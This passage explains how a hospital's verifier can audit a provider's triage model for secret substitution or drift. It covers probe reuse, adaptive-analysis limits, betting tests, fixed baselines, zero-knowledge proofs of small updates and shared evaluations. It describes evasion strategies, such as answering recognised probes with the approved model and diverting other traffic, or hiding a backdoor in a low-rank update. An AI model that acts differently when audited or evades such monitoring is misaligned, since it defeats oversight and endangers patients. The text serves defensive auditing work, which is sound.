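Drawing 200 probes at random from the whole bank each month, with repeats allowed, is much weaker than using new probes each time. By December, the provider would on average have seen 62% of the bank, including about 123 of that month's 200 probes. If it answered those with the approved model and everything else with the modified one, the December audit would catch it about half the time, compared with 98.8% if all 200 probes were new.

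The verifier also needs spare probes. Repeating a disputed audit with the same questions would give the provider time to prepare, so each retest uses 200 new probes. Two spare sets would increase the bank to 2,800. The extra answers are easiest to record in January, because the verifier may not have access to the approved model later.

Rotating between several writing styles, or between real notes from different wards, makes it harder to infer the unused probes from the used ones. The verifier should build this variety into the bank from the start and give each month's sample a similar mix. Otherwise, a change in the flip rate could reflect a change in the questions rather than in the model.

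### Reusing probes that the provider never sees

Using each probe only once matters less when the provider doesn't see the queries, for example because the audit runs in a TEE. The provider can then learn about the probes only from the results. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they test many models on the same held-out data and let each score guide the next attempt.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the danger of reusing test data. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples with random labels, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. But when the researchers used the test data to help choose 500 variables and then tested the model on the same data, its measured accuracy was over 63%.

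One remedy is to limit how many sequences of results the provider could have seen. Suppose any fixed model has probability β of passing a test it should fail. If there are L possible sequences of earlier results, a provider that adapts to them can pass with probability at most Lβ.

The hospital's 7% model passes a single audit 1.2% of the time. If the verifier reused the same 200 hidden probes all year, the limits for the December audit would be:

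| What the verifier publishes | Possible sequences of 11 earlier results | Chance that the modified model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping after the first failure | 1 | at most 1.2% |
| Pass or fail, stopping after the second failure | 12 | at most 14% |
| Pass or fail, never stopping | 2,048 | no useful limit |
| Flip counts, stopping after the first failure | about 2 billion | no useful limit |

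In the first row, the provider can reach the December audit only by passing every earlier one. It could have predicted that sequence of passes, so the results don't help it adapt. The verifier should therefore publish only the verdict and replace the probes after a failure.

To report numbers as well, Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout. The hospital's version would have a public practice set, a secret set, and a budget B:

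1. The verifier calculates the flip rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, it reports the practice rate. This tells the provider only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the secret rate with random noise added and reduces B by one.
4. When B reaches zero, the verifier stops answering and needs a new secret set.

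The algorithm can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them use any of the budget. But with B = 1, the published formula for its formal guarantee requires about 4.2 million probes to report 12 flip rates to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the formula's constants for direct use, and looser settings worked in their experiment with 10,000 test examples. A bank of 2,400 probes is still far too small for the formal guarantee, so the verifier is better off publishing verdicts instead of flip rates.

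The guarantee holds even if the provider adapts deliberately, as long as the audit stays within the budget and the provider learns nothing about the secret set in any other way. It doesn't apply over an ordinary API, because the provider receives the probes.

Any such method also has a limit. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) describes a series of questions whose answers reveal which items are in a secret sample, if the questioner knows the distribution they came from. For a sample of n items, the attack takes on the order of n² questions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can keep giving accurate answers beyond about that point. For 200 probes, n² is 40,000, so a provider that gets twelve verdicts a year is far below this limit. A provider that can automatically test models against the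 secret set might reach it.

### Twelve audits in a year

With new probes each month, the provider fails an audit if at least 7 of 200 answers differ. An unchanged model fails 0.43% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0043)¹² ≈ 5%.

Repetition also helps to catch a provider that sends a random quarter of requests to the modified model. One audit catches it only 24% of the time, but twelve catch it with probability

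1 − (1 − 0.236)¹² ≈ 96%.

This assumes that the diversion continues all year and that the provider doesn't learn to recognize the probes.

The verifier can also pool all 2,400 answers at the end of the year. An unchanged model averages 24 flips and the partly diverted service averages 60. A limit of 40 separates them well:

| Rule | False alarm rate over the year | Chance of catching a quarter diverted all year |
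|---|---|---|
| Fail at 7 flips in any audit | 5% | 96% |
| Fail at 8 flips in any audit | 1.2% | 81% |
| Fail at 40 flips in the pooled answers | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Pooling works better because it uses evidence that is lost when each month is judged separately. A provider with five or six flips every month passes every audit, but an honest provider would almost never have that many flips month after month.

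But the hospital can't wait until December to learn that its triage model changed in January. Pooling can also hide a late change. If the provider switched completely to the modified model just before the December audit, the pooled average would be 36 flips, and the provider would fail only about 27% of the time, compared with 98.8% if the December audit were judged alone.

An error in the noise estimate also affects every audit. If the true noise rate is 1.5% instead of 1%, an honest provider has about a 32% chance of failing at least once in the year. If the verifier can still run the approved model, it should recheck the calibration before making a serious accusation.

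### Looking at the evidence after every audit

An ordinary statistical test loses its guarantee if the verifier reruns it each month on the total number of flips so far, because each run is another chance for a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

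Tests based on betting avoid this problem. The verifier starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the flip rate has risen from 1% to 2.5%. After each probe, it multiplies its money by the probability of the result at a 2.5% flip rate divided by the probability at 1%. A flip multiplies the money by 0.025/0.01 = 2.5, and a matching answer multiplies it by 0.975/0.99, or about 0.985.

If the true flip rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

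0.01 × 2.5 + 0.99 × (0.975/0.99) = 1.

The verifier therefore can't expect to make money from an unchanged model. Ville's inequality caps its chance of ever reaching $20 at 1/20. The verifier can check its balance after every probe, fail the provider as soon as it has $20, and still keep the false alarm rate at 5% or less, however long the audits continue.

A month with two flips reduces the verifier's money to about 30% of what it was, and a month with five flips multiplies it by about 5. Five flips in both January and February turn $1 into nearly $25, so the provider fails in February even though it passed both monthly audits. If a quarter of requests go to the modified model all year, the provider fails this test more than 99% of the time.

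The verifier loses money in months without a change. After six months with two flips each, it has less than a tenth of a cent, and six more months with five flips each would not bring it to $20. It can instead divide its starting dollar into twelve equal parts and start betting with a new part each month. The provider then fails in October if a change begins in July and causes five flips a month. But a change present from January takes four months to detect instead of two. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues also include tests for changes that begin partway through, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring language models as the same compromise between false alarms and delay.

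Betting tests also let the verifier choose probes based on earlier results. If several stroke patients' ratings flip in March, the verifier might want more stroke cases in April. It should commit in January to a rule for these choices so that it can't pick convenient probes later. It also needs a separate noise estimate for stroke cases, because the test's guarantee fails if their normal flip rate is above 1%.

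*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting test for a regulator that has certified a model and can later reach it only through an API. A program scores each answer for some property, such as toxicity, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the next one. The regulator can also set a tolerance ε, and the test divides each payoff by exp(ε) so that it doesn't react to changes smaller than ε.

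The researchers removed the safety training from three language models, saving ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It falsely flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time. The published procedure sends every prompt to both the old and new models, but the hospital's verifier could use the answers it recorded in January.

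### Why the original baseline matters

Suppose the provider fine-tunes the model before every audit, and each update changes 0.5% of the answers. If the verifier compares each month's answers with the previous month's, 1% differ because of noise and 0.5% because of the update, for an average of three flips. Each audit has a 3.2% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the year's twelve audits fails is about 32%.

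If the verifier compares each audit with January's answers and few answers change back, the flip rate reaches 4% after six updates and 7% after twelve. The verifier then has a better than 90% chance of detecting the drift by the sixth audit.

Comparing with the previous month would also mean sending the same probes twice, giving the provider a chance to recognize them. Comparing with the original baseline avoids this because the verifier already has an answer for every unused probe. The border-input test by Chauvin and colleagues also uses a fixed baseline, but their earlier survey of live services compared drift with its recent average. That comparison works well for sudden changes, but a slow change can raise the average along with it.

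### When the provider updates the model openly

If the provider announces an update, the old flip limit no longer applies, because the new model is supposed to differ. The verifier should record a new baseline only after evaluating the new version in the same way as the original. Otherwise the provider could replace the model through a series of small updates, each of which resets the flip count to zero.

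The steps follow the same order as in January, and the verifier again needs unused probes. It should also keep the old answers, so that each later audit gives two flip rates. One shows whether the provider is still running the June version, and the other shows how much the model has changed since the first approval. The second rate shouldn't make the provider fail the audit, but a high value would be a reason for a full clinical review.

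Clinicians' time may be the most expensive part of that evaluation. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) offers a way to use less of it. The method predicts scores for all the test prompts and corrects them with true labels for only a random sample. The evaluator can make some prompts more likely to be sampled than others, provided it sets the probabilities before seeing the labels. A betting test lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

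### Proving that an update is small

A provider may claim that an update is too small to need a full review. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, developed zero-knowledge proofs for such claims. Let W₀ be the approved weights, W* the new ones and Δ = W* − W₀ the change. The provider publishes commitments to both sets of weights, and the verifier sets one of three limits for each block of the model:

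- A norm limit restricts the overall size of the change, √(Σ Δᵢⱼ²), to at most ε. If only two weights change, by 0.3 and 0.4, the norm is 0.5.
- A rank limit requires Δ to be a sum of at most r simple tables, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. LoRA fine-tuning produces changes of this form.
- A sparsity limit allows at most k weights to change.

To prove the rank limit, the provider commits to the r columns and rows. The proof system turns these and the weights into polynomials, and the verifier compares the two sides at a random point. A change of higher rank would pass with probability below 2⁻²⁴³. For sparsity, the provider commits to a list of changes, and the verifier checks that random weighted sums of the listed changes match those of the actual changes. For the norm, the proof adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this several times,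 and checks that every total is below a threshold, since large changes tend to produce large totals.

Shang and colleagues ran 500 trials of each kind of violation. The proofs rejected every rank-16 change presented as rank 8, every change to 500 weights presented as a change to 100, and 498 of the 500 changes whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. They rejected no honest updates.

The norm result is hard to reconcile with the published formula. With 40 random sums and the stated error setting of 0.005, the threshold is about 4.4ε. A change with a norm of 1.5ε should exceed that threshold in only about 13% of trials. The norm proof therefore needs further testing before a verifier relies on it.

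In another test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with rank-8 LoRA. The complete proof covered 73 blocks, took 6.2 minutes to generate and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and was 1.7 MB. When they lowered the limit to rank 4, the proof system rejected the update in every attention layer. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these times are only approximate.

The proofs limit how the weights change but not how the model behaves. Even a small change can reverse an answer that was nearly tied, and a low-rank change can contain a backdoor. The hospital could use a valid proof to decide how much retesting an update needs, but would still have to run new probes.

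### Making old attestations expire

An update should also invalidate proofs about the previous model. Uddin and colleagues tested this with two versions of a small mortgage-approval model, trained on different portions of real 2022 data. Each version had its own key for checking proofs. Each version's proof passed with its own key, and the first version's proof failed with the second version's key.

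This protects the hospital only if the verifier has the key for the current model. If the provider secretly retrains the model and keeps presenting the old proof with the old key, the proof still passes. The design therefore also ties each proof to a particular audit period and to newly selected data.

### Sharing one evaluation among several auditors

If several hospitals buy the same triage model, each may want to audit it. Separate evaluations cost more and, if they draw on a shared bank of test cases, use it up faster. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the provider can do most of the work once. The parties fix the model, the scoring rules and a program that generates test cases. A public value drawn later, such as a lottery result, determines the cases. The provider scores its model on all of them, and each auditor checks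 a random selection.

Suppose the provider evaluates 10,000 cases and reports an error rate two percentage points below the true rate for those cases. It must have misreported at least 200 of them. An auditor that checks 149 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported case. In general, to detect a discrepancy of size g, the provider must run on the order of 1/g² evaluations, but each auditor needs to run only on the order of 1/g.

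The provider must not know in advance which cases an auditor will check. The cases themselves are public, so each new audit needs a new draw. The method assumes that the model stays fixed and that auditors can obtain its true answers. Over an API, auditors would also need proof that the answers came from the committed weights.

The result also applies only to the generated cases, which may differ from real patients, especially in small groups. If auditors use real patient records instead, each needs its own set of on the order of 1/g² records, unless a trusted organization collects one set for everyone.
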